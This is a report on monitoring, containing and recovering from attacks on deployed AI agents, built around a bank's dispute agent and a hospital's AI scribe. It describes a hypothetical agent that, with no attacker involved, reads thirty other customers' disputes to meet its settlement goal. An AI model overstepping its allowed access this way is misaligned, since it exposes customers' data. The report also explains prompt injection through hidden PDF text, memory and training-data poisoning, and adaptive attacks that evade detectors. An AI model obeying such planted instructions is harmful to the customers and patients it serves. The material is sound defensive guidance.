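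A detector's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar material. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on its own test data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related topics from public sources. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, and its maximum is 1.) No threshold on any of the detectors Shire and Kim trained kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these texts. They chose the texts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of everyday performance. But bank customers often write about security, and a detector may well block a customer who pastes a scam message into her complaint, even if the bank asked her to include it.

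Detectors also score some attacks as clearly safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three published detectors on one kind of attack and then tested them on others. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The average score for the missed attacks was almost always close to zero, which means the detector rated them almost certainly safe. A bank therefore cannot catch these attacks by sending borderline scores to an analyst. All three detectors, which came from two suppliers, let through the same type of indirect injection, so buying a second product may add less protection than it appears to.

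### What happens when attackers adapt

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try again. Chen and colleagues found that injections in their original form succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against each of seven agents. When an automated attacker could revise the injections up to 64 times per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

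They then put their trained detector in front of one of the weaker agents, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeed | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 79% | 60% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 94% | 84% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 98% | 91% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but it mostly just delayed a persistent attacker. It also blocked about 7% of clean pages, which made the agent perform worse.

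*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a smaller study, reports a result in the same direction. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 when the attacker took account of how the detector worked. Twenty attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but a fall from 19 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance.

After each failure, the laboratory attackers saw how the agent had behaved and could start again from the same point. A dishonest merchant would see only whether he won the dispute, and would need another disputed sale for each attempt, so success rates against the bank could be much lower. The difference in results between 8 and 64 attempts also suggests that the bank should count suspicious documents by merchant and look more closely at anyone who sends a second one.

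### Unusual sequences of actions

Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, so in principle they can catch new attacks. But normal activity varies a lot, so they can also raise false alarms. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector that compared a model's responses with a statistical baseline. On realistic inputs, it flagged 92% of normal responses. Comparing each response only with earlier answers to the same test question reduced this to 30%. Even then, the detector caught only 60% of attacks in which the model carried out an injected instruction without any trace in its answer.

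That weakness is a reason to check tool calls as well as answers. The dispute agent normally reads the complaint, looks up one payment, writes to one merchant and makes a decision. A session with forty look-ups and no decision is unusual, regardless of what is in the final letter. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a model that checks whether an agent's plan suits the task and whether its steps are in a sensible order. Its F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94 when normal and faulty plans were equally common, and it took 32 milliseconds per plan, fast enough to run before the agent acts.

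Zavrak's detector checks a session only after it ends, when the bank may already have paid the refund. It caught 77% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 11% of normal ones. A simpler method using the same text caught 93% and wrongly flagged 7%. When the attacker had changed only a tool's input, Zavrak's detector caught just 37% of the attacks. At the bank, such an attack could send a refund to the wrong account even though every step happened in the right order. A rule comparing the account number with the customer's file would easily catch this.

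Zavrak also found a flaw in how researchers often test such detectors. If the same tasks appear in the training and test data, the detector can learn to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. With metadata alone, this overlap raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.90. A bank shown a score of 0.90 should ask whether the vendor tested the product on tasks that were not in its training data.

### Drift

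A detector that judges one session at a time will miss a gradual change across thousands. Banks often track such changes with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of some quantity today with its distribution when the bank validated the model. The bank sorts its cases into bins, works out the share in each bin and adds up:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

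Suppose that half of all disputes were for less than $100 when the bank validated its fraud score, and that 70% are now. The lower bin contributes (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.067, and the upper bin contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. Neither term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so a value of 0.17 would be worth investigating.

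The PSI cannot show why the shift happened. Perhaps customers are buying more small items before Christmas, or fraudsters have discovered that the bank checks small claims less carefully. The PSI also misses changes in how the inputs relate to fraud. If the mix of small and large claims stays the same but more of the small ones become fraudulent, the PSI for claim size is zero while the fraud score becomes less accurate. The bank will find out only when it learns the true outcomes of the disputes, which may take weeks.

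Small samples cause false alarms. With ten bins and 100 new cases, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about 0.09, so a clinic that checks its AI scribe every week could easily see drift where there is none. The index can also miss rare attacks, since 20 in a million sessions are far too few to change it noticeably.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles one million sessions a day, of which 20 are attacks. If its detector catches 95% of the attacks, it raises 19 true alerts. If it also flags 0.1% of the normal sessions, it raises about 1,000 false alerts. Less than 2% of the alerts are then real, because there are about 50,000 times as many normal sessions as attacks.

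| False alarm rate | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Checking 1,019 alerts at five minutes each takes 85 hours a day, which is the work of about eleven full-time analysts. Because nearly all the alerts are false, the analysts would probably start closing them without reading them properly. Catching every attack instead of 95% would add one true alert a day, whereas reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001% would remove 990 false ones.

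Published detectors are far from that rate. At the strictest setting that Chen and colleagues report, their detector flagged 0.83% of clean pages, which would mean about 8,300 false alerts a day at the bank. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of the alerts from its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, would be real, assuming that 8.1% of cases are bad. With 20 attacks in a million sessions, the same monitor would raise about 56,000 false alerts a day, and about 0.03% of its alerts would be real.

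Real filters also flag many harmless pages. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.09 million different pages that the filters on a deployed browser agent had flagged as suspicious. Three language models checked these pages and confirmed an injection in 5.3% of them. Some of the filters were deliberately broad, so this figure is not a fair measure of the best one.

A second check can help. If it catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly passes on 1% of the false alerts, the analysts receive about 18 true alerts and 10 false ones. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. The customer who pasted a scam message into her complaint could easily set off both. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a suspicious document followed by an unusual tool call.

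Language models could do some of the checking, but they also raise false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models explained real attacks fairly accurately but labelled a lot of harmless activity as attacks. They seemed too sensitive to odd names and high volumes of activity. A model may therefore be more useful for writing up an alert than for deciding whether it is real.

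### Poisoned medical models

All of these detectors have difficulty catching poisoning because the session looks normal. A doctor can ask an ordinary question and get a false answer without the model making any strange tool calls.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied language models trained on data containing medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they started with the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with it, and examined the resulting models.

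These models repeated more misinformation on the chosen topics and also gave more harmful answers on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. Models trained without the added misinformation also make mistakes, so the increase over their error rate matters more than the 7% itself. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

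The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A hospital therefore could not detect this kind of poisoning from a vendor's benchmark scores. Careful prompting and further training did not repair the models.

The researchers had more success screening the answers. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks them against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease, and can flag claims that the graph does not support. NYU Langone reports that in a simulation this caught 91.9% of the malicious content almost immediately, and that the software runs on consumer hardware.

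The method still missed about one false answer in twelve. Its value also depends on how often it flags correct advice, for instance about a drug too new to be in the graph. It would be less useful for the scribe, because a knowledge graph can confirm that a drug treats high blood pressure but not that the doctor prescribed it to this patient.

A large training dataset offers little protection against poisoning, whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of samples. Alber and colleagues measure the poisoned data as a share, and estimate that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 earlier studies that the absolute number matters, and that 100 to 500 samples can be enough however large the dataset is. The two claims may be compatible, because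 a hidden trigger that affects only certain cases should need less poisoned data than a general change in medical knowledge.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest detecting poisoning by comparing the outputs of models from different vendors, or of current and earlier versions of one model, and asking clinicians to review the cases where the outputs differ. They say that nobody has validated this method or worked out its cost. It would fail if all the models had been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

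### Monitoring the whole application

Zhang and colleagues argue that no improvement to the language model will prevent every failure, so organisations should expect failures and monitor the complete application, much as security teams monitor computers on a network. On their view, it is too narrow for a bank to monitor only the model's inputs and outputs.

One of their examples is a medical agent with long-term memory. An attacker inserts a false record into the memory, and a clinician later asks the agent about a dose. The question is harmless and the agent reasons correctly from its memory, but it gives a dangerous dose because the record is false. A monitor on the model would detect nothing unusual in that exchange, but a log of memory changes would show when the false record appeared and who wrote it.

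Experiments by Chen and colleagues support checking a document separately before the agent starts work on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model had recognised that injection as an attack in a separate test. The researchers also examined 194 attacks that got past their detector and changed something in the test system, such as a file or a message. In 182 of these, the agent finished the user's task as well. A bank that measured only whether disputes were settled and customers were satisfied would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

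Zhang and colleagues propose their scheme in a position paper and do not test it. The full scheme would be expensive to run, and every additional log contains more confidential text. Attackers may also target the logs, because they can hide by altering them. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the number of events the application sent with the number the monitoring system received.

Good records also let the bank measure its progress. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose metrics that a team can calculate from an agent's logs, including the rate of unsafe actions, the rate of actions outside the agent's role and the time taken to contain an attack.

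The hospital can monitor the scribe's drafts and the doctors' corrections, but not the whole scribe, because the vendor holds most of the records. If doctors suddenly correct twice as many doses as usual, something has changed, and the hospital can ask the vendor for the logs. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

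### When nobody has attacked

An agent can behave like an intruder even when there is no attacker. Galletti (2026) warns in the *American Banker* opinion article *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, and that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time.

Suppose a bank tells its AI dispute agent to settle every case within two days, and a merchant doesn't reply. The agent opens thirty other customers' disputes with the same merchant to see who usually wins. A human fraud investigator might do the same, with permission, but in the logs the agent's behaviour looks like the start of a data theft.

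This session contains no injection, so a classifier would not find one. The rule about opening more than one customer's account would flag the session, and so would a detector that looks for unusual sequences. An analyst who finds no hidden instructions in the documents should still keep the alert open, because the agent has read thirty customers' records.

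## Containing an incident and restoring service

Once an analyst confirms that the dispute agent has followed a merchant's hidden instruction, the bank has to limit the damage while other customers wait for their money. Switching the agent off would work, but a smaller step is often enough.

### From slowing down to shutting down

The table lists eight containment actions for the dispute agent, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

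| Action | What it stops | What keeps running | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the request rate | Rapid repetition of an attack | Everything, more slowly | Raise the limit |
| Block an input | One document, sender or phrase | All other disputes | Lift the block and rerun the cases on hold |
| Remove one tool | One kind of action, such as refunds | Look-ups, letters, drafts | Enable the tool again |
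| Revoke a credential | Everything the agent does through that account | Work that needs no access to the account | Issue a new credential |
| Freeze memory or the retrieval store | New false entries and the use of suspect ones | Disputes that don't depend on those entries | Release entries after checking them |
| Require human approval | Actions that a person rejects | All work, at the reviewers' speed | Return to automatic action in steps |
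| Return to an earlier model | Faults that came with the new version | The whole service, perhaps less accurately | Reinstall the new version after repair and testing |
| Stop the system | All new actions by the agent | Only the fallback | Restart in phases |

A rate limit caps the loss while people investigate. If the agent may pay at most 50 refunds an hour and the average refund is $240, an attacker can take about $12,000 in an hour. The limit does not stop an attack that needs only one action, such as sending a customer's payment history to a merchant.

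Blocking an input is quick but easy to get around. The merchant might get past a block on his PDF by changing one word. A post on Microsoft's security blog describes lists of blocked inputs as necessary in an emergency but useless as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt.

Removing a tool is more dependable, because it works whatever the PDF contains. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends being able to revoke an agent's access to one connected system within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. The bank can do this only if it built the agent with a separate switch for each tool.

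The effect of revoking a credential also depends on how the agent's access was set up. The dispute agent uses one account to read transactions and start refunds, so revoking that account's credential stops both. With two accounts, the bank could cut off refunds and still let the agent look up payments. A leaked key needs replacing in any case. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* notes that exposed credentials require action even if the logs show no related activity.

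Freezing an agent's memory can mean blocking new entries or hiding existing ones. The bank usually needs both, because a false note the agent has already saved will keep influencing its decisions.

Requiring human approval keeps the service running if there are enough reviewers. At six minutes each, reviewing 2,000 disputes a day would take 200 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers. They also need to see the merchant's PDF itself, because the attack may have manipulated the agent's summary of it.

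Rolling back to an earlier model makes sense when an update introduced the fault, but it does little against a hidden instruction that the earlier model would also follow.

The AI Safety Institute recommends isolating the smallest possible unit, such as one model or one external service. It warns that an organisation that can control its AI system but cannot see what went wrong will tend to shut down too much.

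### What a kill switch has to do

A kill switch immediately suspends or deactivates an AI system. A reliable switch acts on something outside the model, because the model receives an order to stop as one more piece of text and may not follow it. For example, a bank could route all of an agent's tool calls through a gateway, and the switch would make the gateway refuse them. The bank could then end the agent's running processes and revoke its credentials.

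Closing the gateway before ending the process or revoking its credential is safer, because many systems automatically restart a process that has ended, and some issue temporary access tokens that stay valid for about an hour after the account is removed. Refunds already in the payment queue need a separate hold.

The AI Safety Institute calls for an isolated, higher-privilege control interface that an anomaly in the AI system cannot affect. At the bank, the switch would need its own login and network connection, and the agent would have to be unable to change the switch's settings. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises. A service that runs all night needs a deputy for each role.

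### Saving the evidence first

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The bank can largely follow both. Removing a tool or revoking a credential destroys almost no evidence, so the bank can do it immediately. Purging memory, rebuilding a retrieval index or restoring an earlier prompt may overwrite evidence, so the bank should make copies first.

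The copies matter because a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators have to reconstruct events mainly from logs. If a PDF containing a malicious prompt works one time in ten, an investigator who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing it fail every time and might conclude that it is harmless.

The session logs already hold the dispute agent's prompts, outputs and tool calls. The bank should save them together with:

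- the standing instructions and model settings in force at the time;
- the model's weights, if the bank runs the model itself;
- the agent's full memory and retrieval store, including the original PDF;
- logs from connected systems, such as the case database and the payment system;
- recent changes to tools, permissions and keys, which the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man includes in its logging list;
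- a record of every containment action, with the time and the person responsible.

A hash of each copy and a list of everyone who has handled it will help the bank show later that nobody altered the evidence.

The investigation should cover what the compromised session could have reached as well as the attacker's known actions. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking which documents the session could retrieve, which tools it could use and which other systems relied on its output.

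AI tools can help read the logs, but the malicious PDF may affect these tools too, so CoSAI suggests running them in an isolated environment. A commercial model may also refuse to analyse an attack because its safety training treats the text as harmful, so Meghnagi and colleagues suggest arranging access in advance to an alternative, such as an open-weight model that the bank can run on its own isolated computers.

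### Turning a playbook into a program

An engineer can follow the instruction "Remove the refund tool", but instructions for software must also specify which system to contact, what request to send and what to do if there is no answer. Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) is a standard format for these details.

OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* defines a playbook as a file of linked steps. Every playbook has a start, at least one action and an end. A playbook can also branch on a condition, repeat steps, run several at once or call another playbook. The table shows one written instruction translated into CACAO's fields.

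| Written instruction | CACAO field |
|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool | `commands`: the request to send to the tool gateway |
| The response software does this | `agent`: whoever or whatever carries out the command |
| Apply it to the dispute system | `targets`: the system that the command acts on |
| Allow one minute | `timeout`: 60,000 milliseconds |
| Then copy the agent's memory | `on_success`: the next step if this one works |
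| If it fails, phone the duty engineer | `on_failure`: the next step if it doesn't |

An "agent" here can be a program or a person, and the term is unrelated to AI agents. A command can be a manual task, such as making a phone call, so one file can combine automated steps with human work. Whether a step needs someone's approval is a separate decision.

Authors can sign a playbook digitally, which lets a bank check that nobody has tampered with it. This check is important because a playbook can revoke credentials. Authors can also score the playbook's likely impact on the organisation from 1 to 100. OASIS suggests a score of 1 for a playbook that investigates without changing anything and a higher score for one that changes a firewall.

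The format distinguishes mitigation, which limits the damage, from remediation, which repairs it. Someone has to reverse the mitigation after the repair, so a bank that writes a step to remove the refund tool should write the step to restore it at the same time.

### One playbook from start to finish

CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection works as follows:

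1. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns.
2. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds one, the next step depends on where the instruction was.
4. For a user's message, the software suspends the session and asks a person to review it. For retrieved text, it applies stricter checks, lowers the document's ranking or removes content. For the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
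5. The software sends an alert and a trace of the session to the security operations centre.
6. It records the incident, and the playbook ends.

The merchant's PDF counts as retrieved text. Removing it protects later sessions, but this branch of the playbook does not pause the session that has already read it or search for other affected disputes. The playbook also has no steps for checking the agent's memory, returning the system to normal, or copying the evidence before removing the document.

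Two other CoSAI playbooks fill some of the gaps. The playbook for memory attacks suspends access to the suspect entries, has analysts examine them, and then deletes or relabels them. The playbook for poisoned retrieval data removes the suspect item, has people review it, and rebuilds the index. CACAO allows one playbook to call another, so the bank could link all three.

The prompt injection playbook would not run as published, although CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes the playbooks as "immediately usable". It uses a "decision" step, which is not one of CACAO's permitted types, and its actions lack the commands that the format requires. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they work in another organisation. Until the bank makes those changes, its staff can use the sample as a checklist.

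### Three approaches to response

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the work into stages by time. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, turn on filters and restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they extend these measures to variants of the attack, using software to look for patterns. Repairing the source of the problem may take days or weeks. Responders monitor the system after each stage, because one successful test cannot show that an unpredictable system is fixed.

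The AI Safety Institute proposes a system that organises incident response by component. It keeps a map of how the parts of an AI system depend on each other and a list of containment measures for them. A separate AI, called the incident judge, works out where the fault began and chooses the smallest measure that will contain it.

In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, a call centre's AI answers questions from an FAQ database. An attacker plants an instruction in the database, and the AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the bad outcome, returns overwhelm the warehouse, nobody can find the cause and the company suspends the AI. In the good outcome, the response system detects the altered entry, switches to a backup FAQ and keeps the service running.

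| | CoSAI's prompt injection playbook | Microsoft | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised by | Where the instruction arrived | Time since the incident began | Affected component |
| First action | Suspend a session, filter a document or disable the agent | Reduce the harm within an hour | Isolate the smallest possible part |
| Next | Alert and record | Cover variants, then repair the source | Restore a safe state and learn from the result |
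| Return to normal | No step | Exit criteria and watch periods | Automatic where possible |
| Support | Sample workflow | Approach that Microsoft uses; no results given | Hypothetical cases |

The incident judge is the least proven part of these proposals. It would have to analyse material that an attacker wrote, so a prompt injection might affect it too. Restricting it to a fixed list of measures would limit what an attacker could make it do, but that could still include stopping a healthy service.

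Microsoft's timetable is easier to adopt. Microsoft asks for at least one containment action that responders can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. An hour is a long time for a system that pays refunds, so the bank may want to remove the refund tool within minutes.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written by a panel of experts for the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends recording how quickly each risk could cause harm, as well as how likely and severe it is. The bank could use those entries to decide which containment actions need the shortest deadlines.

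### Why a clean model is not enough

Engineers can often repair conventional software by installing a corrected version and checking that the fault is gone, but reinstalling an AI agent's model does not change its memory or retrieval store.

CoSAI describes a research attack called MINJA, in which the attacker needs only to talk to the agent. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to save false reasoning in its memory and use it in later answers. A clean copy of the model would still read the false entry from that memory.

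The bank could restore a copy of the agent's memory from before the attack or delete the bad entries one by one. If the attack began on 3 March and the bank discovered it on 20 March, restoring the copy from 2 March would remove all the false entries, but also 18 days of genuine case history. Deleting individual entries keeps that history, but may miss later notes that the agent based on a false entry. Records of which entries the agent used for each response make these notes easier to find.

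Deleting the PDF from the retrieval store may not be enough either. The search index can hold its own copy of the text or a numerical representation of it, so the bank also has to update or rebuild the index.

Retraining is necessary if bad data have reached a model's training set. If the bank regularly retrains its fraud-scoring model on the outcomes of past disputes, each dispute that the agent wrongly settled for the merchant becomes an example of a genuine purchase. The bank has to correct those outcomes before it retrains the model.

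Even a successful repair can cause new problems. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that changing the prompt, the filters or the model can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. They recommend keeping a set of attacks and ordinary tasks and running the full set after every repair. A rollback to an earlier version needs the same tests because it can fail if other parts of the system have changed.

The bank has to run each attack many times. If the malicious PDF fails 300 times in a row, the bank can be about 95% confident that the attack works less than 1% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This result applies only to that PDF and the tested version of the agent, so the tests should also include reworded versions of the PDF, since attackers usually reword an attack after it is blocked.

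### Fallback and unfinished transactions

While the agent is suspended, clerks can settle disputes by hand. Ten clerks who each settle 80 disputes a day would handle 800 of the 2,000 that arrive, so the backlog would grow by 1,200 a day. The bank has to decide in advance which customers to help first, such as those who have lost their rent money. Simple rules could settle the smallest claims without reading merchants' documents, but fraudsters would eventually learn to exploit them.

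The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If a false note caused the failure, an earlier model or a clerk who reads the same note may make the same mistake.

Stopping the dispute agent can also leave transactions half finished. The agent may have ordered a refund without recording it, or told a customer that her money is on its way without ordering the refund. If it restarts from the beginning, it could pay the same refund twice. Giving each refund a unique number prevents this, provided the payment system rejects any number it has already processed.

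To reconcile the cases, clerks compare the agent's log, the case system and the payment ledger. The ledger settles whether money has moved.

| Payment ledger | Case system | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid | Case still open | Checks the decision and closes the case |
| Refund waiting | Case still open | Holds the payment until the check is complete |
| No refund | Customer told to expect one | Pays it if it is due, or writes to her again |
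| No refund | Closed in the merchant's favour | Reviews the case if the agent used suspect text |

### Criteria for returning to service

CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually, with set criteria, approval from senior managers and closer monitoring than usual. For the dispute agent, the criteria could be that:

- engineers know how the instruction took effect and have closed that route;
- they have cleaned the memory, the retrieval store and any affected training data;
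- the original attack and reworded versions fail in repeated tests;
- the agent handles ordinary disputes as well as before;
- clerks have reconciled every unfinished case;
- logging, alerts and the kill switch work;
- the manager responsible has approved the return.

The bank may not be able to meet the first criterion. Microsoft observes that a fault can result from a combination of training data, retrieved text and a user's input, and that an investigation may not isolate a single defect. In that case, the bank could bring the agent back with fewer permissions, for example to draft decisions for clerks.

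### A worked example

In this invented incident, an alert at 10:02 on a Monday reports invisible text in a merchant's PDF receipt. A second alert shows that the agent has just saved a note that this merchant's evidence needs no checking. An analyst reads the PDF and declares an incident at 10:10.

The analyst has to judge the incident's severity. Meghnagi and colleagues describe OWASP's method, which scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and takes the highest as the overall score. The five are the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finance (scored together), and the effort needed for repair. The analyst gives this incident 3 for reputation and finance and less for the others, so its severity is 3.

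At 10:14, the response software removes the agent's tools for paying refunds and closing cases. The agent can still look up payments and draft letters, which clerks now check. An engineer copies the memory and retrieval store, saves the PDF and the session logs, and freezes the memory. The bank leaves the agent's credential in place because nothing suggests that anyone has stolen it.

By 10:40, a search has shown that the agent read the PDF in six disputes. It used the false note in 17 others whose own documents were harmless, so blocking the PDF would not have helped in those cases.

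Over the next 24 hours, the security team finds invisible text in receipts from two more merchants. Engineers change the system so that the agent receives only the text a person would see on the page. This stops the hidden instructions but not visible ones, such as a sentence in small print.

By Thursday, the engineers have deleted the false note and the entries based on it, and rebuilt the retrieval index. They have also changed the agent so that a merchant's document cannot create a memory entry about that merchant. Clerks have reviewed all 23 disputes and found that the agent wrongly refused 19 refunds, worth $4,560 in total. They now pay those refunds. Of the other four cases, two were correct refusals and two had stopped halfway. The data team corrects the 19 outcomes before they reach the fraud score's training data.

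The original PDF now fails in all 300 tests. A new version with a visible instruction succeeds in 4 of 300, so the bank requires a clerk to approve every refusal based on a merchant's document.

The following Monday, the agent goes back into service for a tenth of disputes, and clerks must approve every decision. After a week without problems, it again pays refunds of less than $100 by itself. Two weeks later, when the watch period ends, it resumes paying larger ones too. Refusals based on merchants' documents still go to a clerk.

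### Practising the response

CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises with different scenarios, as well as hands-on drills that test containment and recovery. Microsoft asks for at least one exercise a year with an AI scenario. For a first exercise, Meghnagi and colleagues suggest an indirect prompt injection that extracts data through a retrieval store.

A discussion may reveal that nobody knows who can suspend the agent on a Sunday, but it takes a hands-on drill to find out whether the kill switch works. The bank could put a harmless test PDF into a copy of the dispute system and ask the team on duty to find it, contain the incident and restore the memory. Leaving some test refunds half finished would let the clerks practise reconciliation. They could also handle real disputes without the agent for a morning to see how many they can manage.

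The bank should record how long detection, containment and recovery take, and compare the times with those from the previous drill. CoSAI advises holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving a real incident.

### When a supplier hosts the model

The bank runs the dispute agent itself, so it controls most of the containment actions. The hospital controls far fewer because the vendor runs the scribe.

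| Action | Bank's dispute agent | Hospital's scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the request rate | Bank | Vendor, though the hospital can reduce the number of users |
| Block an input | Bank | Hospital can withhold a document; vendor adds filters |
| Remove one tool | Bank | Hospital can stop drafts from entering the record |
| Revoke a credential | Bank, for its own accounts | Hospital, for the scribe's access to patient records |
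| Freeze memory or retrieval | Bank | Vendor, for anything it stores |
| Require human approval | Bank | Hospital; doctors already sign every draft |
| Return to an earlier model | Bank, if the provider still offers it | Vendor |
| Stop the system | Bank | Hospital can stop using it; vendor can shut it down |

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) aims to give every component exactly one accountable party. In its example, a chatbot reveals personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting access to data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot decides which data it may access and maintains the response procedures.

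The bank holds both of the last two roles, so it cannot rely on the model provider to respond to the malicious PDF, even though the weakness is in the model. The hospital depends on the scribe's vendor for much of the investigation and repair.

If responsibility for handling an incident is unclear, each company may blame another. In one of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical cases, an AI agent ships goods after reading a malicious report. The model's developer insists that the model is working normally, the provider mentions an unexpected command, and the customer cannot determine the cause because it lacks the records.

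The contract should therefore give the hospital access to the scribe's prompts, outputs, retrieved passages, memory changes and model versions. It should also set a deadline for delivering them, perhaps 24 hours, and require the vendor to suspend routine deletion when the hospital reports an incident. Otherwise, the records may not exist. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few logs, and only briefly, to protect privacy.

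CoSAI expects platform providers to notify customers of incidents and commit to response times, but leaves the specific times to the contract. The hospital might ask for a phone call within an hour of a confirmed incident that affects its patients, and for 30 days' notice of a routine model change. The vendor's emergency contact must be able to suspend the service or restore an earlier version at any hour.

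The hospital should also help decide when the scribe goes back into service. The contract could require the vendor to explain what it repaired and share its test results. The hospital could then run its twenty recorded consultations through the repaired scribe before doctors start using it again.

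## Deciding which responses run without human approval

Containment actions can run with a human in the loop, where a person approves each action first, or with a human on the loop, where software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The better choice for each action depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### A threshold for acting at once

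Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that builds up while a person reviews it, and F the cost of acting needlessly. If the bank waits, it loses L when the alert is real, so waiting costs pL on average. If it acts at once, it pays F when the alert is false, so acting costs (1 − p)F on average. Acting at once is better when

pL > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + L).

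Two cases with invented figures show how widely the threshold can vary. Needlessly revoking the dispute agent's credential might cost $200 in staff time and delays, while an attacker could take $50,000 during a review. Needlessly halting the fraud model that screens all the bank's payments might cost $2 million in missed fraud and blocked customers, while leaving a compromised model running during a review might cost $500,000. The table applies the rule to an alert that is 5% likely to be real.

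| | Revoke one agent's credential | Halt the bank-wide fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting needlessly (F) | $200 | $2 million |
| Loss during review (L) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 0.4% | 80% |
| Average cost of waiting | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Average cost of acting at once | $190 | $1.9 million |
| Better choice | Revoke at once | Wait for a person |

So the same weak alert justifies revoking the credential and comes nowhere near justifying the halt.

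Even the detector whose alerts were real less than 2% of the time exceeds the 0.4% threshold. But it raised about 1,000 alerts a day, or one every 85 seconds, and an agent that loses its credential that often cannot work. The $200 estimate holds only for an occasional revocation. The bank could keep the cost low by giving each session its own short-lived credential, so that a false alert interrupts work on only one dispute.

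### Faster reviews and milder actions

L depends on how quickly someone looks at the alert. If a rate limit holds the agent's refunds to $12,000 an hour, a $50,000 loss takes about four hours. If an analyst always answers within five minutes, L falls to $1,000 and the threshold for revoking the credential rises to 17%. A bank with no night staff therefore has more reason to automate than one with analysts on duty.

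Faster review doesn't always raise the threshold. Halting the fraud model costs more the longer it is off, so a quick review reduces F as well as L. If both grow at a steady rate, faster review lowers the cost of either mistake but leaves the threshold at 80%.

The rule also assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share q, the threshold becomes F / (F + qL). For example, instead of halting the fraud model, the bank could hold all payments above $5,000 for checking. If this costs $20,000 on a false alert and prevents half the loss on a real one, the threshold is about 7%.

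This milder option makes halting the model harder to justify. Halting would prevent another $250,000 of loss if the alert were real, but would cost another $1.98 million if it were false. Halting is therefore the better choice only when the probability that the alert is real is above about 89%, compared with 80% when the alternative was to do nothing.

### Where the rule can mislead

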